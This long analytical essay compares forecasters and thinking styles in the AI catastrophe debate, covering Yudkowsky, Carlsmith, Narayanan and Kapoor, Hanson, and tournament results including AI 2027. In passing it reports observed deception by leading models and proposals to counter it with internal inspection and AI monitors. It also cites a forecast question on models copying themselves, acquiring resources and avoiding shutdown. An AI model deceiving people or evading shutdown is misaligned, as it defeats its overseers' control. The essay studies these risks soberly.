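Yudkowsky answers many opponents and is rarely polite to them. He opens the section on training by imitating someone who thinks machine learning is a wish-granting genie. He predicts that some readers will "rationalize" reasons that human evolution is a poor guide to AI and will mistake their own inside view for an outside view. But he also responds to specific proposals, including reading the system's internal workings, training it only to imitate human text, having AI systems check one another, and keeping the system confined. His definition of alignment is generous to his opponents, since it counts any method that leaves survivors.

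Yudkowsky's preface to the original post of *AGI Ruin* helps to explain why the list is so long. He says that people arrive with different ideas about why AGI would be survivable, and each wants the point that seems obvious to them answered first. Having failed to find a good order, he settled for "a poorly organized list of individual rants". Many of the items are therefore replies, and their number depends on how many objections people have raised. The same is true of the material that Yudkowsky and Soares offer with their book in *Resources for Introduction*, where each chapter's page answers common questions and readers can submit new ones. A writer who does this is engaging with critics, but may still answer all of them from the same theory.

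Carlsmith makes one of the strongest objections to the book in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He takes seriously the worry that AI systems will have alien motivations, but says this is fatal only for systems that pursue long-term goals so hard that any flaw in the goals becomes a disaster, and that developers don't need to build those. He mainly has in mind systems with intermediate capabilities, which could help make later ones safe. Yudkowsky argues, in items 5 to 7 and 30 of his list, that a system weak enough to be safe is too weak to prevent someone else from building an unsafe one. They therefore disagree about how much a moderately capable AI could help, and whether there would be time for it. These are much better questions to argue about than whether AI minds are alien, because evidence about them will arrive before anyone builds a superintelligence.

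Narayanan and Kapoor say at the outset that they are stating a worldview and won't reply to every counterargument. They begin their discussion of misalignment with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that destroys humanity because its only goal is to make paperclips. They reply that a system which took instructions so literally would fail at small tasks, such as fetching paperclips from a shop without stealing them, long before anyone trusted it with large ones. This argument works against a system too stupid to understand what people want. The harder case, which they discuss next, is a system that does understand and behaves accordingly until it can get away with doing otherwise. They acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but call it "a mere engineering problem", which developers can manage by inspecting a system's internals and using other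 AI systems to detect it. That could be right, but they give the argument only a few paragraphs, even though their conclusion about safety depends on it more than on almost anything else in the essay.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes six of their theses, including that control without alignment is enough and that policymakers can give a "speculative" risk low priority. Narayanan and Kapoor refused to answer it point by point. They explained that Scott Alexander, who wrote the reply, had identified different cruxes from theirs, so the two sides would keep talking past each other. He thought recursive self-improvement was central, while they had barely mentioned it because they believe the obstacles to powerful AI lie mostly outside the technology. Their refusal doesn't look like evasion, since they have also taken part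 in eight to ten moderated conversations with people who disagree with them and begun work on a joint statement with the people behind *AI 2027*.

Carlsmith is the most willing of them to point out weaknesses in his own side's arguments. Pessimists often say that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, and that AI could come to control the fate of humans in the same way. He calls this suggestive but "far from airtight", since chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no part in designing humans, whereas humans will be able to control much about how they build AI. To explain why he gives his third premise only 40%, he says that tests will probably reveal many problems before deployment, that companies will fear lawsuits and bad publicity, and that training against visible power-seeking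 may do much to prevent it. He then describes how these safeguards could fail.

By these five questions, *AGI Ruin* is closest to the hedgehog type, mainly because of its near-certainty and its impatience with other views. *AI as Normal Technology* is surprisingly similar in structure, with a framework that covers many subjects and has to be accepted or rejected as a whole, but it is much less certain in tone and more open about how it could be wrong. Carlsmith's report is closest to the fox type, even though it examines only one mechanism. This comparison doesn't show whose forecast is better. Even among people whom researchers tested directly, thinking style explained little of the difference in accuracy.

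### LeCun and Marcus

The label is harder to apply to two other prominent skeptics, the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. LeCun argues that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, because a system that learns to predict text doesn't acquire a working model of the physical world or the ability to plan in it. Marcus argues that neural networks will remain unreliable unless developers combine them with systems that handle symbols and explicit rules.

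Each position appears to rest on one mechanism, a missing ingredient. That alone would be a poor reason to dismiss the risk, because someone may supply the ingredient, and LeCun himself has proposed designs for systems that would have it. His reassurance about catastrophe rests on a separate argument, that machines won't want to dominate people unless somebody builds that desire into them. Because this claim is about goals, it could be true or false whatever happens to language models.

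Marcus's case shows that believing AI lacks a key ingredient does little by itself to determine someone's other views about AI. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, which LeCun opposed. Marcus was skeptical of the technology but still wanted to slow it down, because he worried about what people would do with unreliable systems. Whether he is also skeptical that AI will cause a catastrophe is a separate question, which commentators who divide the debate into two camps tend to miss.

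These outlines of a long public dispute are enough only for a provisional answer to the first question and part of the second. The other three depend on details the outlines omit: the probabilities LeCun and Marcus have put in writing, the predictions about language models they have withdrawn or defended, and their replies to the strongest argument that larger models will acquire the missing abilities. Those details have not been checked here, so a verdict on either man's style would be a guess based on his reputation. Fame was only weakly related to accuracy in Tetlock's study, so it cannot stand in for the missing evidence.

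## Whether one deep theory can beat many models on AI

Calling *AGI Ruin* hedgehog-like is a criticism only if relying on one theory is a bad way to forecast this kind of event. Tetlock's experts forecast elections, growth rates and borders, which have many historical precedents. Machines overtaking people at nearly everything has none, so someone with a good causal theory might do better than someone who averages several loose comparisons. Yudkowsky has argued for something like this since at least 2005, mostly against the economist Robin Hanson.

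### What a theory can do without a record

Engineers regularly make successful predictions about things that have never happened. *The Outside View's Domain* (Yudkowsky 2008), a dialogue between Plato and an invented critic, uses the example of the Moon landing. Very few of the ways to put together metal, tubes and explosive fuel produce a craft that lands on the Moon, so the engineers must have known in advance which ones would. They had no earlier landings to count, but they knew how the parts behaved and calculated what the whole would do.

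He makes a similar point about poison in *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008). Someone who has seen hemlock kill other people can predict that Socrates will die after drinking it. A chemist who has never seen a hemlock poisoning could make the same prediction from knowing what the coniine in hemlock does to the junction between nerves and muscles, and would be right even about the first person ever to drink it.

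Sometimes a single mechanism also makes every other consideration irrelevant. People who drink a cup of wine at dinner nearly always survive the evening, and so do people in good health and people dining with friends. If a chemist has found hemlock in the cup, averaging her forecast with those three frequencies would still give the drinker a good chance of living. Averaging would be absurd here, however open-minded it looked, because it would dilute a correct model with three irrelevant ones.

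### Choosing a reference class for AI

Hanson's side of the argument starts from a distinction in psychology that Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo drew between two ways of forecasting a project. Taking an "inside view" means thinking through the project's details, while taking an "outside view" means ignoring most of them and using the statistics of similar projects. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, an October 2005 message to a mailing list for futurists, Hanson asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine how an innovation would come about instead of checking how long similar innovations took. Yudkowsky replied that an outside view means looking up what happened the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing, and that picking analogies that support an argument was "a whole different ballgame".

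The experiments behind the outside view involve much the same task each time. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) describes two of them. In one, people who gave detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who were simply asked for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In the other, students expected to finish their essays ten days early but finished one day early. They said they had finished past essays one day early too, so they would have made a better forecast by repeating that answer and ignoring their plans. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel after seeing many balls come out of it.

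Nobody has a barrel of past superintelligences, so people choose a class that resembles the case in some respect, and the answer depends on the choice:

| Reference class | Who has proposed it | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs in the coming of a new world | taw, a user of the forum LessWrong | Nothing much will happen |
| Sudden jumps in growth: animal brains, humans, farming, industry | Hanson | An economy that doubles every week or two |
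| Changes in what does the designing: the origin of life, human design | Yudkowsky, to make a point | A complete break with the past |
| General-purpose technologies such as electricity | Narayanan and Kapoor | Decades of gradual change |

Yudkowsky calls arguments over which past events AI resembles "reference class tennis". If AI improves itself explosively, people will say afterwards that it resembled the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, they will say it resembled the start of farming, and if nothing happens, they will say the warnings resembled earlier prophecies of the end of the world. These comparisons don't help much in predicting the outcome.

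Even after choosing a reference class, a forecaster must decide how to extrapolate from it. By Hanson's figures, as Yudkowsky reports them, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the number of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, the number of farmers every 860 years, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Growth in each new period was roughly 60 to 270 times faster than in the one before. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives a next doubling time of three weeks to three months, so Hanson's estimate of one to two weeks must rest on more than this division. The series also gives no date for the next jump. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson puts human-level AI at least a century away, partly because studies of innovation show that progress comes mostly in small steps.

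AI timelines depend just as much on which trend one extends. A guest on the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, remarked that people who look at the recent pace of AI progress expect full automation by 2027 or 2030, while extending the share of the economy that AI has automated so far would give centuries. The post *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* criticizes Hanson for giving no rule for when such trends apply. A very large nuclear bomb would change the world economy in minutes, far faster than any previous transition, and nobody takes that as evidence that the bomb won't work.

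Hanson answered the charge of loose analogy in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (2008), arguing that every comparison leaves out some details and should be judged by whether the details it keeps suit its purpose. One needs a hammer's length, the mass of its head and the energy it loses in recoil to work out how hard it hits, but its texture and colour to decide whether it would look good on a wall, and neither description is deeper than the other. He thought that economists' studies of innovation and growth had produced the right descriptions for thinking about machine minds, and in a comment on Yudkowsky's reply he added that thousands of researchers had vetted them over decades. Earlier that year, commenting on *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, he had said that what looked to Yudkowsky like a surface similarity might be a causal one to someone who knew the right concepts.

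Yudkowsky replied that anyone who groups farming, industry and self-improving AI together already assumes that the same sort of process drives all three. That seems right, and it means that a reference class for AI can't replace a theory, because it contains one. But this doesn't favour Yudkowsky's theory over Hanson's. Economists have tested their concepts against a great deal of past growth, but people produced all of that growth, and it is unclear how far those tests count once machines do the inventing.

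### What people mean by the outside view

By 2021 the phrase "outside view" had spread well beyond statistics. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, recommended that people stop using it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, had published a summary of the research on superforecasters two years earlier and urged readers to use the outside view much more. He changed his mind after noticing how many different things people did in its name:

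- reference-class forecasting;
- extending a trend;
- "foxy aggregation", which means answering a question by several methods and averaging the answers with intuitive weights;
- correcting for a bias, for example by moving a date later because one's friends are all excited about AI;
- deferring to a large group, such as experts in a survey or the stock market;
- distrusting a claim because it sounds weird;
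- calling something unlikely "on priors", often with no data behind the prior.

He also listed Ajeya Cotra's model of when transformative AI will arrive, which some people call an outside view and others an inside view.

Kokotajlo's main complaint is that experiments support only the first item, and that people use its good reputation to justify the rest. He estimates that only about a fifth of the uses of "outside view" he came across involved a reference class. His post opens with someone's claim that people have to rely on the outside view because nobody has seen AI take off. Kokotajlo thinks this is backwards, since the outside view would work far better if there had been many take-offs to count.

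Foxy aggregation is the item closest to what Tetlock's foxes do. Kokotajlo's example is someone who finds a model compelling but says "to stay foxy I'm only assigning it 50% weight". The evidence for averaging comes mostly from combining different people's forecasts. The Good Judgment Project taught people to average their own estimates only alongside other techniques, so nobody can tell how much the averaging helped. These results don't support giving a model 50% weight just to seem open-minded.

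Kokotajlo doesn't oppose any of the methods or recommend relying on one theory. In the comments, he ranked the superforecasters' procedure highest, which is to break a question into parts, start each part from a reference class, adjust cautiously and look for other people's views. He ranked a weighted sum of "inside" and "outside" views below that, and intuition alone last.

In the comments, Yudkowsky predicted that people would start calling their analogies "reference classes". He proposed a test: an argument is an analogy if the new case differs from the examples in the class more than those examples differ from one another. Kokotajlo added the distinction to his post. By this test, every row of the table above is an analogy, including Yudkowsky's own. Another commenter replied that the two differ only in degree. Even treating next year as a draw from the last ten years takes some judgment,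 and people can bend any method towards the answer they want.

A more substantial objection was that most items on the list do share an approach, which is to look for patterns without relying on a detailed account of causes. The commenter who raised it thought Tetlock's results count broadly against trusting one's own detailed account of a complex subject, even where nobody has tested the particular alternative. He also pointed out that tournament forecasters face many possible reference classes for every question and still choose tolerably well. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks reference class tennis makes the method useless, but it is weaker for AI, because tournament forecasters can learn from their scores which kinds of class tend to work.

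A later LessWrong reviewer thought the post's slogan, "taboo the outside view", had made conversations worse, and would have preferred advice to ask people what they mean by "outside view". Kokotajlo called this milder version sensible but stood by his own advice. *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) had already suggested a simpler fix, which was to use several reference classes and say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view".

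### Averaging a theory with its rivals

Suppose that one theory gives a catastrophe a 90% chance, and that the other models a forecaster takes seriously all give it 5%. If the forecaster puts 20% of the weight on the theory, the pooled forecast is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5% = 22%

Other weights give very different answers:

| Weight on the theory | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 13.5% |
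| 20% | 22% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 80% | 73% |
| 100% | 90% |

Changing the models' forecasts matters much less than changing the weight on the theory. With the weight still at 20%, raising the theory's forecast from 90% to 99% moves the pooled figure only from 22% to 24%, and cutting the other models' forecast from 5% to 1% moves it to 19%. Doubling the weight moves it to 39%. Two people could agree on what each model implies and still end up at 10% and 80% because they weight the models differently, so arguing about the details of the models may not resolve their disagreement.

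The 20% weight could easily be arbitrary, since a forecaster might arrive at it by listing five models and weighting them equally. If the forecaster thinks of five more models that also give 5%, the theory's weight falls to 10% and the pooled forecast to 13.5%, although nobody has learned anything about AI. If the other four original models all rest on one assumption, they arguably count as a single model, and the pooled forecast rises to 47.5%. So people can choose a list of models to get the answer they want, just as they can choose a reference class.

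Someone who believes the theory can fairly object to the 22%. The table below shows each forecast's expected Brier score, where lower is better, if one side or the other has the probability exactly right.

| Forecast | If the theory is right (true chance 90%) | If its rivals are right (true chance 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.18 | 1.54 |
| 22% | 1.10 | 0.15 |
| 5% | 1.63 | 0.10 |

If the theory is right, averaging does badly, only somewhat better than ignoring the theory. Averaging is best for someone who doesn't know which side is right and gives the theory a 20% chance. That person should expect to score 0.34 by saying 22%, against 0.40 for saying 5% and 1.27 for saying 90%, where lower is better. Someone who justifiably gives the theory a 95% chance of being right should say about 86%. The believer and the fox can therefore use the same formula, but they need to settle what justifies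 giving a theory a 95% chance.

(They may not need to settle it before acting. A 22% chance of a catastrophe would justify very expensive precautions. The higher figure matters most for measures such as halting AI development altogether, whose own costs would be enormous.)

### How a theory earns its weight

Foxes answer that a theory deserves weight if it has predicted things correctly. Its holder's conviction counts for little, because many theories that felt decisive have predicted badly. Those of the hedgehogs Tetlock studied did so even after he allowed for hard questions and near misses.

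In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Plato gives a version of this answer. He says that people trust engineers' calculations because such calculations have succeeded many times, and that people shouldn't trust detailed models at all where there is no record of success. The chemist with the cup of hemlock is in the same position as the engineers. Her theory deserves nearly all the weight because chemistry has correctly predicted the effects of many other substances.

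Bayes' theorem gives the weight a theory should gain or lose when its predictions are tested. Suppose the theory that starts with 20% of the weight gave some earlier event an 80% chance, while its rivals gave it 30%. If the event happened, the theory's weight should double to 40%, which raises the pooled forecast of catastrophe from 22% to 39%. A second success with the same probabilities would raise the weight to 64% and the forecast to 59%, and a third would raise the forecast to 75%. If the first prediction had failed instead, the weight would have dropped to about 7% and the forecast to 11%. So a theory can quickly come to dominate the forecast if it keeps predicting what its rivals don't expect.

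But if the rivals had also given the event 80%, the weights would not change when it happened. Good behaviour by today's AI systems does little to settle the dispute over *AGI Ruin* because both sides gave it similar odds.

Vague predictions have a similar weakness, as Yudkowsky has partly acknowledged. In *The Weak Inside View* (2008), he recalls Hanson suggesting that they check Yudkowsky's theory against past economic growth curves. This surprised Yudkowsky, because it had never occurred to him that his theory should produce numbers. He thought it could support only loose conclusions such as "things should speed up here". A commenter objected that nobody can refute a forecast without a date. Yudkowsky answered that he couldn't give a date he didn't know, which is honest but leaves others with little to score.

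Yudkowsky does have an example where a loose theory looks better than a precise trend. Moore's Law is the observation that computing power doubles about every 18 months, and some futurists extended it far past the point where machines think much faster than people. Yudkowsky pointed out that human engineers produced the trend by thinking at human speed. If the engineers were machines thinking a million times faster, they would do ten million years of thinking in ten calendar years, and it would be strange if chips still improved only a hundredfold in that time. This is hard to disagree with, but it only predicts what would follow from having such machines, not whether people will build them soon or whether they will be dangerous.

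Another commenter replied that computers already do much of the chip design, yet progress hasn't accelerated, because each generation is harder to design than the last. He added that companies that had bet on computing moving faster or slower than the trend had failed. Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't know how to take the disagreement further. He thought it would be interesting to compare how the two methods had done when an argument about causes contradicted a trend, but he couldn't think of a historical case. A couple of failed companies are also too few to establish a record, so neither method had much evidence behind it for this sort of question.

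Some people had argued that AI reached the intelligence of an insect just as computers reached the power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI should arrive when computers match a human brain. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post noted that the roboticist Hans Moravec had compared the machines of around 1990 to insects, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom had said the same in 1998 about machines of the 1970s. Experts seem to find insect-level intelligence whenever their theory predicts it. A reply defended Bostrom on the grounds that his remark reads like a joke and that his larger point, that early AI failed partly because computers were too weak, has held up well. The first commenter accepted much of this and concluded that careful measurements of what insects and machines can do would be more trustworthy than impressions.

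The fox's reply also depends on a reference class, namely theories that felt decisive. A believer can object that the class should include physics, where such theories have done superbly. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky suggests telling the cases apart by whether people routinely predict results in advance with great precision. He says this is the sign that they understand the parts precisely, and that detailed models beat statistics where they do. When Hanson challenged him in 2008, he ranked precise models first, statistics from many similar cases second and imprecise models last, and said that he didn't yet have an engineer's grasp of how to make AI safe. He also says in the dialogue that reasoning about a poorly understood process justifies even a tentative conclusion only when the support is extremely lopsided.

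This is hard to reconcile with the near-certainty of *AGI Ruin*, unless the support had come to heavily favor one side by then. Yudkowsky could say that an outcome is sometimes easier to predict than the details, as with a skydiver who has no parachute, but we are certain about the skydiver because we have experience with falls.

Hanson continues to press this point in *Vet Abstractions*, where he advises people who discuss ideas outside universities to test their concepts against examples before relying on them. He says the lack of such testing is his main criticism of the AI risk debate. Yudkowsky accepts the principle of testing. He has described asking colleagues to show him the code for an AI experiment before telling him the result, so he could see whether his theory predicted it. Correct predictions would be a good reason to give the theory more weight, provided that people with rival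 theories had also written down predictions for the same experiments.

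## What scored forecasts about AI show so far

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and test forecasts, collected predictions about the same events from people who disagreed about AI risk, as part of its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some of those events have since had time to happen.

### The 2022 tournament

The tournament had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. (The Forecasting Research Institute's pages are inconsistent about which group had 80 members and which had 89.) According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for both accuracy and persuasive explanations.

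The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. These figures cover all causes, and a catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of the world's population within five years. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

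There are reasons to doubt these numbers. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts were not representative of their fields. A commenter on the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. In a separate survey, the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds ("1 in 1,000") than when they answered in percentages. A member of the institute's staff replied that the size of this effect had surprised the team, but expected it to be smaller among the tournament's participants, who had thought more about the subject or were more used to probabilities.

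### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the institute scored them in a report that September. Four were about how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and when it would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The table uses figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* to show the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

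| AI progress by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but neither group did well. Scored as a yes-or-no question, the Olympiad gives a Brier score of 1.91 for a 2.3% forecast and 1.67 for an 8.6% forecast, where 2 is the worst possible score.

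On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios favours the experts by about 65 to 1, but this assumes the four events were independent. All four depended largely on how fast language models improved after 2022. If that was a single surprise, the evidence favours trusting the experts over the superforecasters by something like three to one.

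The experts overestimated progress in climate technology by more than the superforecasters did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The specialists thus expected faster change than the generalists in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect fast progress in it. If so, the experts' success on AI is partly due to working in a field that happened to advance quickly.

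Over all 38 questions the groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, beat the individual forecasters. Tetlock had earlier found that statistical models did better than even the best foxes. The institute gives a similar reason for its own result, which is that many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The no-change rule must have failed on the AI tests, where scores rose steeply, so its lead came from other subjects. Someone who followed it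 on every question would have had a good total score but missed the rapid progress in AI, the most important development of the period.

The institute divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their forecasts of disaster by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk were all close to zero, which is the most important result for the AI dispute. So neither skeptics nor pessimists can cite the better forecasters as support for their view. The test is weak, though. With 169 people, it would miss a true correlation of 0.09 about four times in five, and that is the size of the correlation between self-rated thinking style and accuracy in the IARPA tournament.

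More answers are due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the evidence will favour the experts by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one, because both groups expected that.

### Are superforecasters foxes?

The AI results are weak evidence that fox thinking failed, because the report doesn't sort anyone by style and superforecasters are only a loose stand-in for foxes. Tetlock and Mellers's team chose the first superforecasters for accuracy. If accuracy is as weakly correlated with foxlike style as it was in the IARPA tournament, the most accurate 2% of volunteers would, on average, be more foxlike than only about 59% of the others.

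A better argument for blaming thinking style is that superforecasters typically start from a reference class and adjust cautiously. This habit would give low forecasts because there are few precedents for rapid progress in AI. Another explanation is that the superforecasters knew less about AI than the experts did.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier contest, run by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, to forecast AI scores on tests including MATH. It reports that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, superforecasters by the widest margin. By the second year the machine learning researchers had improved their calibration, while the superforecasters went on underestimating. Their slowness to learn from a large miss fits poorly with the view of superforecasters as model foxes.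 But the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was among the best calibrated, so people didn't need to be AI researchers to do well. The two studies both include MATH, so they shouldn't count as two separate failures.

Predicting the pace of AI also differs from predicting catastrophe. Only the first of Carlsmith's six premises is mainly about what AI will be able to do, and he gave it 65%. If fast progress made that premise certain and changed nothing else, his overall estimate would rise from 5% to about 8%. Someone who foresaw the Olympiad result has earned more trust about AI capabilities, but most of the disagreement with Yudkowsky or with Narayanan and Kapoor is about what happens once AI has them.

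### Two camps that stayed apart

The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people with opposed views on AI to work out why they disagreed so much, a method called adversarial collaboration. The institute reports that the "concerned" group, all experts, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the "skeptical" group, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

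Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed four possible explanations in an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He put the groups at 25% and 0.1%, apparently their starting positions. He rejected the explanation that the groups had not engaged with each other. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and largely understood the other side's arguments by the end, but they hardly changed their forecasts.

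The evidence did not support the second explanation, that the groups disagreed because they expected different things in the next few years. If it had been right, events would soon have shown which group was closer to the truth. The researchers asked participants how they would change their forecasts if various things happened by 2030. Learning the answer to the best of these questions was expected to close the gap between the groups by only about one percentage point, out of roughly 25.

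One of the questions shows why. It asked whether an independent body such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would conclude that the leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The skeptics said that this would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance of happening. To be consistent, they should lower their estimate only to about 0.09% if it didn't happen, which they thought 99% likely. Both groups agree that such a finding would be alarming, but they disagree about whether to expect it.

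(These are predictions of how people would react. Since Tetlock's experts updated too little after surprises, the real movement could be smaller still.)

The evidence favoured Karger's other two explanations, that the groups differ about the longer run and about how the world works in general. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI (extinction, or a halving of the population together with a large drop in wellbeing) at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. The groups' risk estimates for this century differ by a factor of more than a hundred, while the concerned group's estimate for the next thousand years is a third higher than the skeptics'. These skeptics therefore consider the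 danger real, and much of the dispute is about when it arrives.

Participants in the 2022 tournament who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. This pattern resembles Tetlock's scale from doomster to boomster. It also suggests that some forecasts of AI catastrophe, and some dismissals of it, depend less on a theory of AI than on a feeling about how fragile civilisation is.

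### The expert panel

Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that roughly half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. It also found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the warnings from heads of AI companies.

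The panel's 2026 results complicate the contrast between cautious superforecasters and excited experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. AGI here means AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The three-year gap is trivial at that distance, but in 2022 the experts gave the earlier date. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute judged from recent test results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

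Readers also need to check what the panel was asked. One of the first questions asked participants to predict how the panel itself would judge AI progress, but the Forecasting Research Institute presented the answers as the chances of each scenario. Someone who is certain that progress will be ambiguous might still predict that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. The institute revised its reporting after critics objected, as a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* records.

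### Forecasts for a single year

Long-range questions take decades to score, so a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked for forecasts of what AI would do by the end of 2025. It drew 421 people, most of them worried about AI. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. Participants could also give ranges that they were 80% sure contained the answer, and about a third did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the forecasts with the results:

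| Question | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real programming problems) | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 41% | 77% |
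| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

On the five tests of AI ability, an average of 81% of the forecasters' ranges contained the result, which is very close to what good calibration requires. Five tests are too few to prove much, since one surprising model can make everyone's forecasts wrong at once. The forecasters were overconfident about revenue and guessed too low, and they overestimated public concern.

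So worried people can make sober forecasts about the near future. But when Epoch AI compared participants who expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2030 with those who expected it later, the two groups forecast test scores about equally well. The second group did slightly better (an average of 0.059 against −0.014, with individual scores running from about −6 to 2), but the gap was well within chance. People can also agree on the next test score and still disagree about its meaning. Epoch contrasts Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, who expects full automation to take decades and thinks test scores are a poorer guide to it than Lifland does.

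### AI 2027 and its critics

The April 2025 scenario *AI 2027* is unusual among pessimistic writing for containing many dated numbers. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared those numbers with events and estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. AI was also speeding up AI research much less than predicted, which the AI Futures Project now attributes mainly to having overestimated the speed-up at the start.

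The headline figure is 75% or 84% when the 15 predictions are averaged individually, and 58% to 66% when they are averaged by category. The forecasters preferred the category average, which is less flattering, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Because of a programming error, their published graph also differs from the trajectory they say they should have published. The length of coding task that AI can handle grew at 0.66 times the pace on the published graph and 1.04 times the pace of the corrected trajectory. Forecasts are ordinarily scored as published, so the relevant figure is 0.66.

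In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. The new estimate leaves out the mid-2025 test scores and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, so it doesn't cover the same things as the earlier one. The project's largest error was expecting the public to pay much more attention to AI than it did. The project also conceded that the section on mid-2026, in which the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, was "more of a miss".

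*AI 2027* cannot have a Brier score because it is a story without probabilities. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the team wanted it to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and accepted that detail makes a story less likely. Its timeline was close to the median forecast of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they began writing. Lifland's median for AI that outperforms the best human programmers was later, 2030, and he now thinks it looks more accurate than the earlier date from the team's model. The team also grades its own predictions in enough detail for others to check, but the grades cover the pace of AI and not the part of the scenario that ends in disaster. A commenter on the *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* discussion observed that nobody can yet grade its claims about alignment.

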